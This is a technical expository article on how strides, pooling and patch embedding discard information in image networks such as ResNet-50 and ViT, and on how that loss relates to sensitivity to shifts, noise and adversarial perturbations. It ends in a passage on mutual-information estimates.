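# Information loss in downsampling layers and the brittleness of deep networks

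## What downsampling layers do and what brittleness means

A deep network for images is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a grid of numbers and computes another, called a feature map, and the last layer outputs a score for each class. The grids usually shrink along the way. A photograph enters a typical classifier with about fifty thousand pixel positions, and the last convolutional layer outputs a grid with forty-nine. Downsampling is any operation that reduces the number of spatial positions in a feature map. Brittleness is a large change in a model's output after an input change that should not matter, such as moving the photograph one pixel to the left. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, attribute brittleness partly to downsampling. How much downsampling contributes is still unsettled.

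### Convolution, stride and pooling

A computer stores a colour image as an array with a height, a width and three channels, one each for red, green and blue. At 224×224 pixels, the usual size for classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the array holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Feature maps have the same form but more channels, each holding the strength of some pattern at each position.

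A convolution computes those strengths with a kernel, a small block of learned weights that might be 3×3, with a depth equal to the number of input channels. At each location, the layer multiplies every weight by the input number beneath it and adds the products to get one output number. It uses the same weights at every location. Each kernel produces one output channel, so a layer with 64 kernels outputs 64 channels. An activation function usually follows, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

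The stride is the step between the positions at which a layer computes an output. For input size $i$, kernel size $k$, stride $s$ and a border of $p$ zeros on each side, Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the output size along one axis as

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

A stride of 2 halves the height and width, apart from border effects. Dumoulin and Visin point out that moving the kernel two positions at a time is equivalent to moving it one position at a time and discarding every other output.

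Pooling replaces each window of a feature map with one number per channel and has no weights to learn. Max pooling keeps the largest value, and average pooling takes the mean. Like a strided convolution, max pooling can be split into two steps. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) writes it as a maximum computed at every position, followed by subsampling.

Zhang's example is a row of eight pixels, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Shifting it one place to the left, with the first pixel wrapping round to the end, gives 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0. The table gives the output of three stride-2 operations for both rows. The convolution has the kernel (−1, 1), which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and so detects edges.

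| Operation, window 2, stride 2 | Original row | Row moved by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with kernel (−1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Max pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

At stride 1, the edge detector would output 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 for the original row, marking all three edges. Stride 2 keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh of these numbers, which are all zero. If the row shifts by one pixel, every stride-2 output marks an edge.

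A layer or network $F$ is equivariant to a shift $T$ if shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, $F(Tx) = T F(x)$, and invariant if the output stays the same, $F(Tx) = F(x)$. A convolution with stride 1 is equivariant, apart from effects at the border, because it applies the same weights everywhere. A strided layer is equivariant only for shifts by a multiple of its stride. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the loss of equivariance for other shifts to subsampling at fixed positions, such as the even ones, regardless of what the image contains.

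Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid with its mean. The mean doesn't depend on where the values are in the grid, so this step turns equivariance into invariance. Azulay and Weiss show that a network with stride 1 throughout and global pooling at the end would therefore give the same output for a pattern and a shifted copy of it, even if nothing like the pattern had appeared in training. Strides larger than 1 limit this guarantee to certain shifts. With five strides of 2 in a row, it holds only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

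Vision transformers downsample in one step, at the input. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, flattens each square into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of $D$ numbers. This step is called patch embedding, and each vector is an image token. It is equivalent to a convolution with kernel size and stride $P$. With $P = 16$, a 224×224 image yields 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. In the Base model $D$ is 768, which equals the 16 × 16 × 3 values in a color patch, so the tokens together hold 150,528 numbers, as many as the image. Some recent vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, then drop some of these tokens.

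### Why networks downsample

The first reason to downsample is to reduce computation. The computation in a convolutional layer is proportional to the number of positions, the number of input channels and the number of output channels. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He and colleagues (2015) designed their residual networks, or ResNets, so that the number of output channels doubles when height and width halve. Input and output channels both double while the number of positions falls to a quarter, so the computation per layer stays the same. Without the stride, each doubling of the channels would quadruple it. Zhang set out to repair strided layers but left ResNet's first strided convolution unchanged, because running it at stride 1 on the full-resolution image would take too much computation. The saving is larger for transformers, since self-attention compares every token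 with every other and its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Using patches of 8 pixels instead of 16 produces four times as many tokens and requires sixteen times as many comparisons.

Downsampling also widens the part of the image that each output number depends on. A 3×3 kernel spans three pixels on the original image. After one layer of stride 2, neighbouring positions are two pixels apart, so the same kernel spans at least five pixels. After five such layers, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so a small kernel deep in the network can respond to an entire face.

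The oldest motive is tolerance to position. Azulay and Weiss trace it to Fukushima, whose neocognitron of the 1980s was a forerunner of today's convolutional networks. Fukushima held that shifting the stimulus would not affect the response of the network's final layer at all. Dumoulin and Visin also present pooling as a source of invariance to small translations. King, Mixon and colleagues (2026) qualify this in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*. They write that pooling keeps the coarse position of a feature but discards its exact place within the window, and that max pooling makes a network less sensitive to translation in some cases and more sensitive in others. In the example of the row of eight pixels, it increases sensitivity.

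### Counting the values in a ResNet-50

Downsampling is not the same as compression, as the fifty-layer ResNet shows. The sizes below are the products of the dimensions that He and colleagues list.

| Stage | Height × width × channels | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution, 7×7, stride 2 | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| Max pooling, 3×3, stride 2 | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 |
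| First residual stage | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
| Second residual stage | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 |
| Third residual stage | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Fourth residual stage (last feature map) | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Global average pooling | 1 × 1 × 2,048 | 2,048 |

The first layer has stride 2 and yet outputs more than five times as many numbers as it receives. It cuts the positions to a quarter, but it raises the channels from 3 to 64, and the second effect is much the larger. Even the last feature map holds two thirds as many values as the image. The steepest single drop comes at the very end, where global average pooling keeps one number out of every 49. (It saves a good deal: a linear layer for 1,000 classes needs about 2 million weights on the pooled values and would need about 100 million on the full map.)

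The number of values a layer outputs does not measure how much information they carry. If all 64 kernels of the first layer were identical, the layer would still output 802,816 numbers, but 63 of its 64 channels would be redundant. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, identify two kinds of loss that the architecture can force regardless of the weights. The first comes from ReLU, which maps all negative numbers to zero. The second comes from a bottleneck, which occurs wherever a layer's kernels read more numbers at a position than the layer outputs there, unless the inputs are so redundant that fewer numbers suffice. The 1×1 convolutions that expand the channels in ResNet-50 have no such bottleneck, and a linear decoder can reconstruct nearly all the variance of their inputs from their outputs at every depth.

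A layer can downsample without losing information. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) replaced strides and max pooling with an invertible operation that moves each 2×2 block of positions into four channels. This halves the height and width but keeps the number of values the same. The network's input can be recovered exactly from any layer before the final averaging and classification. The larger version had a top-1 error (the share of images whose highest-scoring class is wrong) of 24.7% on ImageNet, equal to that of the ResNet they compared it with, so a network can classify well without progressively losing information. However, it needed 181 million parameters to the ResNet's 26 million, and a version with 29 million had an error of 26.7%.

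### Shifts, noise and adversarial perturbations

Whether a model counts as brittle depends on which changes to an image should not change its answer. King and colleagues point out that a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a model would be right to change its answer. Tests of brittleness therefore use changes that don't alter what the object in the picture is.

The mildest change that exposes brittleness is a small shift, applied equally to every image and not chosen to cause errors. Azulay and Weiss shifted ImageNet photographs by one pixel and found that this changed the network's top predicted class up to 30% of the time, though the rate was closer to 5% for some networks and ways of shifting. People could not see the difference between the original and shifted images.

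Random noise adds an independent random number to each pixel. An adversarial perturbation is also a small change spread over many pixels, but it is found by searching for a change that makes the model err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first described such perturbations and compared them with random noise on handwritten digits. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

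Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain the gap with a linear model, in which the output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$. If every input changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when the weights are of similar size. For the 150,528 numbers of a ResNet-50 input, this makes the searched change nearly 400 times as effective as the random one, although both change each number by the same amount. For a real network, they take the signs from the gradient of the training loss $J$ with respect to the input, which gives the change $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$.

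That argument doesn't involve strides or pooling windows. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples even for linear classifiers that take pixels as input and have no strides or pooling. So downsampling cannot be the whole cause of adversarial weakness, though it may contribute to it.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarially perturbed inputs that are recomputed as its weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and perturbed digits equal weight in the loss, and the error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control runs that trained on random noise of the same maximum size had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, so training on noise gave almost no protection against perturbations found by search.

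### How could losing information make a model more sensitive?

Jacobsen and colleagues dispute the common view that convolutional networks succeed by progressively discarding image variation that is irrelevant to the task. On that view, downsampling should make a model more stable. If a layer discards the difference between two images, it gives the same output for both, so every later layer does too, and the prediction is the same.

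The edge detector above, however, became more sensitive to a shift after discarding half of its outputs. Which half it discarded depended on where the stripes lay relative to the sampling grid, so shifting them by one pixel swapped the outputs the layer kept with those it dropped. In signal processing, this problem is called aliasing, in which fine detail turns into false coarse detail. It is a plausible explanation, at least for shifts, of why losing information can make a network more sensitive.

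Information loss is harder to use as an explanation for adversarial perturbations. A perturbation that changes the prediction must have passed through every layer, so it cannot lie wholly in any layer's null space, the set of input changes that leave the output of a linear operation unchanged. An explanation based on information loss must therefore be less direct. For example, a layer may have discarded evidence that would have outweighed the perturbation in later layers.

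## Working out what each operation discards

The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that an operation maps to it, so finding the pre-images shows what the operation discards. For most downsampling layers, this requires only the kernel size, the stride, the number of channels and sometimes the weights, and no test images.

Consider rows of four values, each split into two windows of two. Plain striding keeps the first value in each window.

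| Row | Plain striding | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 2, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| 1, 3, 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |

Plain striding and max pooling both reduce [4, 0, 2, 2] and [4, 3, 2, 1] to [4, 2], while averaging keeps the two rows distinct. Averaging instead merges [4, 0, 2, 2] with [1, 3, 2, 2], which striding and max pooling keep distinct. All three operations turn four numbers into two, so each must merge some rows, but they don't all merge the same ones.

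### Rank and null space

A linear operation multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, $y = Ax$. Plain striding, average pooling and patch embedding are linear, and so is a convolution before its activation function. (Many layers also add a constant to each output. It is the same for every input, so it makes no difference here.) A change $v$ lies in the null space of $A$ if $Av = 0$, since then $A(x+v) = Ax$. The rank of $A$ is the number of independent values in its output, meaning values that are not weighted sums of the others. For an input of $n$ numbers, the rank-nullity theorem gives

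$$\dim(\text{null space}) = n - \text{rank}(A).$$

For the rows of four values, the matrices are

$$A_{\text{stride}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Striding and averaging both have rank 2, so each has a two-dimensional null space. Striding discards all changes of the form $(0, a, 0, b)$, and averaging discards all changes of the form $(a, -a, b, -b)$. Subtracting [4, 0, 2, 2] from [4, 3, 2, 1] gives $(0, 3, 0, -1)$, which has the first form. Subtracting [4, 0, 2, 2] from [1, 3, 2, 2] gives $(-3, 3, 0, 0)$, which has the second. The null space of a linear operation doesn't depend on $x$, so each operation discards the same changes for every input.

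The same count works for a whole convolutional layer. Apart from border effects, a convolution with stride $s$ turns $H \times W \times C_{in}$ input values into $HWC_{out}/s^2$ output values. Its rank can't exceed the number of outputs, so its null space has at least

$$HW\left(C_{in} - \frac{C_{out}}{s^2}\right)$$

dimensions whenever this number is positive. A layer with stride 2 must therefore output at least four times as many channels as it receives, or it is certain to discard something. The invertible operation in i-RevNet multiplies the channels by exactly four. ResNet-50 only doubles them from one residual stage to the next.

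Rank doesn't measure how much a matrix shrinks the directions it keeps. A direction shrunk to a thousandth of its length still counts as kept, although rounding or noise may obscure what remains. The singular values of $A$ measure this shrinkage. They are the factors by which $A$ stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular input directions, and the directions with a factor of zero span the null space.

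### Applying the count to ResNet-50 and ViT-Base

Where ResNet-50 passes from one residual stage to the next, it sends the data through a main path of three convolutions and a shortcut with one, then adds the results. In the original design, both paths start with a 1×1 convolution of stride 2. He, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* that this convolution ignores three quarters of its input. The kernel covers only one position at a time, and the stride makes it skip every other row and column.

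At the entry to the second residual stage, the feature map has 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, and the shortcut reads 784 of them. It therefore reads only 200,704 of the 802,816 input values, and its null space covers three quarters of the input dimensions. The shortcut outputs 401,408 values, half as many as the input contains, but at least half of these outputs are redundant, so counting them understates the loss. The main path can't recover the discarded values, because its first convolution reads the same 784 positions.

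Earlier 3×3 convolutions have already mixed each position with its neighbours, so some of the information in the skipped values survives in the values that are kept. ResNet-B, a variant, moves the main path's stride to its 3×3 convolution, which covers every position, and top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rises from 76.21% to 76.66%. Because the gain is only 0.45 percentage points, most of what the original skipped was evidently redundant for classification. Several widely used implementations adopted this variant, so two models called ResNet-50 may discard different information, and readers have to check the code to find out which version is in use.

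For patch embedding, we compare the number of values in a patch with the dimension of the embedding. ViT-Base has 768 embedding dimensions, which matches the number of values in a 16×16 colour patch, but a 32×32 patch has 3,072 values. In *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed the null spaces of several pretrained models. The table compares their results with the smallest null space that the patch and embedding sizes allow.

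| Model and patch size | Values per patch | Embedding dimension | Smallest possible null space | Computed null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, 16×16 | 768 | 192 | 576 | 576 |
| ViT-Small, 32×32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 | 2,688 |
| ViT-Base, 32×32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| ViT-Base, 16×16 | 768 | 768 | 0 | 2 |
| ViT-Base, 8×8 | 192 | 768 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-Large, 16×16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

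Each model lost exactly as many dimensions as its input and output sizes required, except ViT-Base with 16×16 patches, which lost two more. With 32×32 patches, ViT-Base discards three quarters of the dimensions of every patch, or 112,896 of the 150,528 in a 224×224 image. Liu and colleagues added clearly visible noise from these discarded dimensions, called the null space, to a photograph, and the model's prediction stayed exactly the same.

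When convolution windows overlap, counting inputs and outputs at a single position can overstate the loss. The bottleneck count of Spiridonov and colleagues compares the $C_{in}K^2$ numbers a convolution reads at each position with the numbers it outputs there. For the first convolution of ResNet-50, these are 3 × 7 × 7 = 147 and 64, which suggests a loss of more than half. Over the whole image, however, the layer outputs more numbers than it takes in, because it reads most pixels at about a dozen positions. Neighbouring pixels are also alike, so natural image patches vary in far fewer directions than they have values, and a linear decoder recovers almost all of the variance in the patches this layer reads. Patch embedding has no overlap, so the count for one patch holds for the whole image.

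### Subsampling by two and the folding formula

The null space of plain striding contains everything at the skipped positions, but this says little about what the loss does to a picture. A description in terms of waves says more. Any row of pixels $x[n]$ is a sum of waves, each with a frequency $\omega$ that measures how far the wave advances per pixel, in radians. At $\omega = \pi$, the finest detail a row can hold, the wave alternates from one pixel to the next. At $\omega = \pi/2$ it repeats every four pixels. The Fourier transform

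$$X(\omega) = \sum_n x[n]\,e^{-i\omega n}$$

gives the strength and position of each wave, and it repeats itself every $2\pi$.

Subsampling by two produces the row $d[m] = x[2m]$. To find its transform $D(\omega)$, note that $\frac{1}{2}(1 + (-1)^n)$ equals 1 for even $n$ and 0 for odd $n$. Multiplying by this factor removes the skipped pixels from a sum over all of them:

$$D(\omega) = \sum_m x[2m]\,e^{-i\omega m} = \sum_n \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (-1)^n\right) x[n]\,e^{-i\omega n/2}.$$

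Since $(-1)^n = e^{-i\pi n}$, the sum splits into two Fourier transforms of the original row:

$$D(\omega) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[X\!\left(\tfrac{\omega}{2}\right) + X\!\left(\tfrac{\omega}{2} + \pi\right)\right].$$

This is the folding formula. As $\omega$ runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ on the new grid, $\omega/2$ covers the lower half of the original frequencies and $\omega/2 + \pi$ covers the upper half. Each output frequency therefore averages a coarse wave with a fine wave that doesn't belong there. For example, $\cos(\pi n/4)$ repeats every eight pixels and $\cos(3\pi n/4)$ oscillates three times as fast, but both have the values 1, 0, −1, 0 at the even pixels.

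If $X(\omega)$ is zero for all $|\omega| \geq \pi/2$, the false term vanishes, leaving $D(\omega) = \frac{1}{2}X(\omega/2)$, and the original row can be reconstructed exactly. This is the sampling theorem for subsampling by two. To lose nothing, a row must contain only waves that take more than four pixels to repeat. *Morphological Representation Theory in the Fourier Inf-Semilattice* (2026) proves the matching result for pooling with a stride. When the filter before the stride satisfies this condition, the stride itself discards no information, and the quality of a reconstruction depends only on the filter.

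Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, give a formula for subsampling an image by a factor $r$ in each direction. The coefficient at each output frequency is the mean of the coefficients at $r^2$ input frequencies, only one of which is genuine. At stride 2, the genuine coefficient is averaged with three aliases.

A convolution or average before the subsampling multiplies each wave by a gain, and the gains determine how much folds. Averaging two neighbours has gain $|\cos(\omega/2)|$. It passes 92% of the coarse wave above and 38% of the fine one, so it is a weak anti-aliasing filter. The edge-detecting kernel (−1, 1) has gain $2|\sin(\omega/2)|$, which is 0.77 for the coarse wave and 1.85 for the fine one, so after striding the fine wave's alias is more than twice as strong as the coarse wave.

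Only a filter that removes every frequency above the limit prevents aliasing entirely. Blurs with small kernels always let some of those frequencies through, so *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) instead transforms the feature map into frequencies, keeps only the low ones and transforms back. This filter retains no more dimensions than plain striding, since both halve a row, but it discards fine detail and keeps the coarse part free of aliasing. That suits images, because natural signals concentrate most of their information in the low frequencies, as *Learning strides in convolutional neural networks* (2022) notes.

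The sampling theorem gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for recovering a signal, and a network's channels can together preserve a signal even when each one violates that condition. Suppose one channel keeps the even pixels of a row and another keeps the odd ones. Both are aliased, but together they contain every pixel. In the folding formula, the odd channel has a minus sign where the even channel has a plus, along with a phase factor that a decoder can undo. After that correction, adding and subtracting the two channels separates the true wave from the false one.

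An experiment by Ribeiro and Schön suggests that trained networks use such redundancy. They trained ResNets with two downsampling steps to identify which of 400 frequencies a wave pattern in a 32×32 image had. A 20-layer ResNet got 99.2% right, although more than half of the frequency components after its downsampling steps were aliased, so the information had clearly survived. When noise made the task harder, adding channels helped but adding layers did not. Ribeiro and Schön hypothesize that redundant channels preserved the information. The effect of adding channels is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

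### Pre-images of max pooling and ReLU

Max pooling is not linear, so its losses depend on the input. For a window of two values, the pre-image of the output 4 contains every window $[4, b]$ with $b \leq 4$ and every window $[a, 4]$ with $a \leq 4$, which form an L shape in the plane. Adding 3 to the second value of [4, 0] leaves the maximum at 4, but adding 3 to the second value of [4, 3] raises it to 6. No nonzero change preserves the output for every input, so in that strict sense max pooling has no null space, even though every pre-image is large.

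The output of max pooling limits the values it drops, since none of them can exceed the maximum, whereas plain striding leaves the skipped values unconstrained. Max pooling also discards the position of the maximum within each pooling region. *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations* (Bruna, Szlam and LeCun, 2013) calls these positions the switches. For inputs with the same switches, max pooling selects values from the same positions and is therefore linear.

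A ReLU layer $y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + b)$ yields an exact equation for each positive output and only an inequality for each zero. For row $a_i$ of $A$,

$$a_i \cdot x + b_i = y_i \ \text{ if } y_i > 0, \qquad a_i \cdot x + b_i \leq 0 \ \text{ if } y_i = 0.$$

Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, turn this into a test for individual inputs. If the rows of $A$ whose outputs are positive have rank equal to the number of inputs $n$, only one $x$ fits and the layer has lost nothing about it. If the rank is lower, a linear program can determine whether the inequalities still confine $x$ to a bounded region or leave it unbounded in some direction.

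They applied the test to a network for handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as input and 3,500 outputs in its first layer. Images that made at least 784 outputs positive could be taken to have a single-point pre-image. Images with fewer than 723 positive outputs had unbounded pre-images, and in between both bounded and unbounded ones occurred. The bounded pre-images were so small that moving within them did not visibly change the digit. In a network whose first layer had only 100 outputs, they turned a 3 into a 6 and into a 4 without changing any of the 100 values. This collision comes mainly from the linear step before ReLU, because mapping 784 inputs to 100 outputs leaves a null space of at least 684 dimensions.

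Bruna and colleagues show that a ReLU layer with $n$ input values and no added constants needs at least $2n$ outputs to avoid losing information about any input. If an input $x$ makes some set of outputs positive, then $-x$ makes the others positive, and each set must have at least $n$ members to determine its input. The first convolution of ResNet-50 outputs 5.3 values per input value, so it meets this requirement, but it could still lose information because its outputs may be redundant.

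### When a signal can be recovered from pooled features

Pooling on top of the filters makes recovery harder, but Bruna and colleagues prove that enough redundancy can overcome it. In their model, a layer multiplies a signal of $N$ numbers by a set of filters and groups the results into $K$ pools. Each pool outputs the sum of its absolute values, their maximum, or the square root of the sum of their squares. If the filters are random, with weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the outputs determine the signal up to its sign with probability 1 under these conditions:

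- $K \geq 4N$ for the sum and the maximum
- $K \geq 2N - 1$ for the root of the squares

The sign of $x$ remains unknown because $x$ and $-x$ have the same absolute values. Recovering a 784-pixel digit would need 3,136 pools if each takes the maximum, or 1,567 if each uses the squares. The conditions for recovery don't include the size of the pools, which affects only how stable the recovery is.

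Stability is a separate requirement. Bruna and colleagues measure it by the largest constant $A$ for which

$$A\,\|x - x'\| \leq \|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs, where $\Phi$ is the layer. (For pooling of absolute values, the distance on the left ignores the sign.) If $A$ is positive but tiny, two very different inputs can have almost the same output, and a small error in the output ruins the reconstruction. Behrmann and colleagues cite i-RevNet as a case of this: many large changes to its input barely move its features, so its exact inverse is highly unstable. Exact invertibility therefore doesn't mean that a network makes use of everything it retains.

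After its first max pooling, ResNet-50 holds 1.33 values per input value. This is far below the factor of four at which the theorem guarantees recovery, but recovery may still be possible below that factor. The theorem covers random filters and arbitrary signals, and knowledge of typical images greatly lowers the requirement. Bruna and colleagues reduced digits to 100 numbers each, and an algorithm that started from similar training images recovered these reduced digits exactly from 130 pooled values. It also recovered 16×16 image patches from 330 values, with a squared cosine of 0.97 between the original and the reconstruction, where 1 is perfect. PhaseLift, a standard method that uses no training images, scored 0.48 on the digits and 0.39 on the patches.

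All three kinds of pooling were about equally hard to invert. Recovery from random starting points was easier when ReLU came before the pooling, even though ReLU also discards values. Both findings might change with a better recovery algorithm, and Bruna and colleagues concede that the theory gives little direct help in designing a network. For a trained model, the counts show what the layers must discard for arbitrary inputs, but how much of a real image is lost has to be measured.

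### Four routes from loss to brittleness

Discarding information does not in itself make a model more sensitive. Plain striding, ReLU, and average or max pooling over non-overlapping windows never increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs. Behrmann and colleagues prove a related fact for ReLU: setting rows of a matrix to zero can't raise its largest singular value. But losing information can lead to brittleness in other ways. Irrelevant detail can alias into relevant frequencies, the values a layer keeps can depend on position, later layers can amplify what remains, and a network can fail to respond to relevant changes.

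Folding makes a harmless change look like a meaningful one. If a faint pattern brightens every even column of a photograph by $\epsilon$ and darkens every odd column by the same amount, a layer that keeps only the even columns gives the same output as if the whole photograph had become brighter by $\epsilon$. Folding also mixes the fine components of random noise with the coarse ones. If each pixel carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, each pixel kept by plain striding still has noise variance $\sigma^2$, whereas averaging over 2×2 windows reduces it to $\sigma^2/4$ and hardly alters smooth parts of the image. This matters only if the other channels also lack the information that would expose the false wave, and the 99.2% accuracy on wave patterns shows that they sometimes have it.

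The dependence on position follows from the same formula. Moving a row by one pixel multiplies $X(\omega)$ by $e^{-i\omega}$, and after subsampling this gives

$$D_{\text{moved}}(\omega) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-i\omega/2}\left[X\!\left(\tfrac{\omega}{2}\right) - X\!\left(\tfrac{\omega}{2} + \pi\right)\right].$$

The factor in front moves the output by half a coarse pixel, as a shift should. But the false wave has also changed sign, so it now weakens the true wave where it used to reinforce it, and vice versa. When the two waves are equally strong, a pattern can vanish in one position and appear at full strength in the next, as happened with the edge detector and its stripes. If there is no false wave, the shift only moves the output.

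Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, count how many different outputs a network can produce as an image shifts. In two dimensions, a total stride of $s$ allows up to $s^2$ outputs, counting those that are shifted copies of each other as one, so a total stride of 32 allows up to 1,024. These outputs differ less when neighbouring values are similar. For example, keeping every other value of 2 2 3 3 1 1 2 2 gives 2 3 1 2 both before and after a one-pixel shift. Mouton and colleagues conclude that striding can make a network more stable under shifts if enough pooling comes first, because striding also reduces how far a pattern moves on the output grid.

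Amplification in later layers is the route most relevant to adversarial perturbations. For a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$, a network $f$ satisfies $f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of its derivatives at $x$. The largest singular value of $J$ limits how much the output can move. Discarding some directions sets their singular values to zero but does not limit the others.

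Discarding redundant evidence can force a network to put larger weights on what remains. Suppose $k$ positions all carry the same evidence and the network needs a score of $w$ times its value. With a weight of $w/k$ on each position, a change of length $\|\delta\|$ moves the score by at most $w\|\delta\|/\sqrt{k}$. If a layer drops three quarters of the positions, the remaining weights must be four times as large to produce the same score, which doubles both this limit and the effect of independent random noise. But if an attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$, the score can move by at most $w\epsilon$ with or without the dropped positions. Whether this kind of loss weakens a model therefore depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation.

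Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, found that the same models are insensitive to changes to an image in some directions and highly sensitive in others. They used gradient descent to alter an image until its embedding, the vector that the model computes for it, nearly matched that of an unrelated image. They had to magnify the changes fifty times to make them visible in print. ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and other data in a common space, then put the altered image in the class of the unrelated one. The models take in more numbers than they output, so changes in some directions must have no effect, but the experiment doesn't show that this loss of information made the models more sensitive in other directions. Comparing models that differ only in what they discard could show whether it did.

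A network that ignores relevant changes fails in the opposite way. Its prediction stays the same when it ought to change, as with the 3 that became a 6 with the same 100 features. This invariance-based error is not brittleness as defined here, but it can contribute to brittleness. A network that has lost the strokes separating a 3 from a 6 must rely on whatever else distinguishes them in the training images, perhaps a faint difference in shading, and a slight change to the shading may then flip the prediction.

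Learning to ignore irrelevant changes can make a model more robust. Liu and colleagues searched for noise that barely affected the output of transformers' later, nonlinear layers, then fine-tuned the models on inputs with this noise added, so that they learned to ignore more of it. The models became more robust to adversarial perturbations and to natural changes in the images.

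## Measuring what a trained network still retains

Researchers first used estimates of mutual information to measure how much of a real image a trained network loses. This led to a long dispute but few usable numbers. A more recent method is to test how well a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output.

### Why mutual information is hard to estimate

For an input $X$ and a layer's output $T$, the mutual information is

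$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X|T).$$

The entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input in bits, and $H(X|T)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the layer's output $T$. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, $H(X)$ is 12 bits. A layer that gives every input its own output preserves all 12 bits, while a layer that sorts the inputs into two equal groups preserves 1 bit. Later layers can't increase the information about the input, a rule called the data processing inequality.

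Mutual information depends on whether two outputs differ, but not on how much. If a layer shrinks the difference between two images to a billionth of its size, the outputs still differ and the mutual information stays the same. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, consider networks without internal randomness whose activation function always rises with its input, such as tanh. For all but a negligible set of weights, the mutual information in these networks is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for a finite set of inputs, so training can't change it. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, adds that most networks give every image in a dataset its own output, which makes the mutual information equal to the logarithm of the number of images.

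To get a number that varies, researchers blur the outputs before comparing them. They usually divide the range of each output value into bins and treat values in the same bin as equal, so the result depends on the bin width. When Goldfeld and colleagues narrowed the bins for a small network with 4,096 possible inputs, the estimate approached the full 12 bits at every stage of training.

Adding random noise to the outputs also makes the mutual information finite, but the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the number of output values. In one experiment on a small network, the error bound of Goldfeld and colleagues required 4 billion samples, although 4 million were enough in practice. The last feature map of a ResNet-50 has 100,352 values, too many for this approach.

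### The dispute over whether training compresses information

The dispute began with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They built on the information bottleneck theory, which holds that a good representation $T$ keeps the information in the input $X$ that is relevant to the label $Y$ and drops the rest. It does this by minimizing $I(X;T) - \beta I(T;Y)$, where a larger $\beta$ favors keeping more information about the label. They trained small fully connected networks with tanh activations on 12 binary inputs and sorted each neuron's output into one of 30 bins. Information about the label rose quickly at first, and then information about the input fell slowly for most of the training. They called this second phase compression and believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

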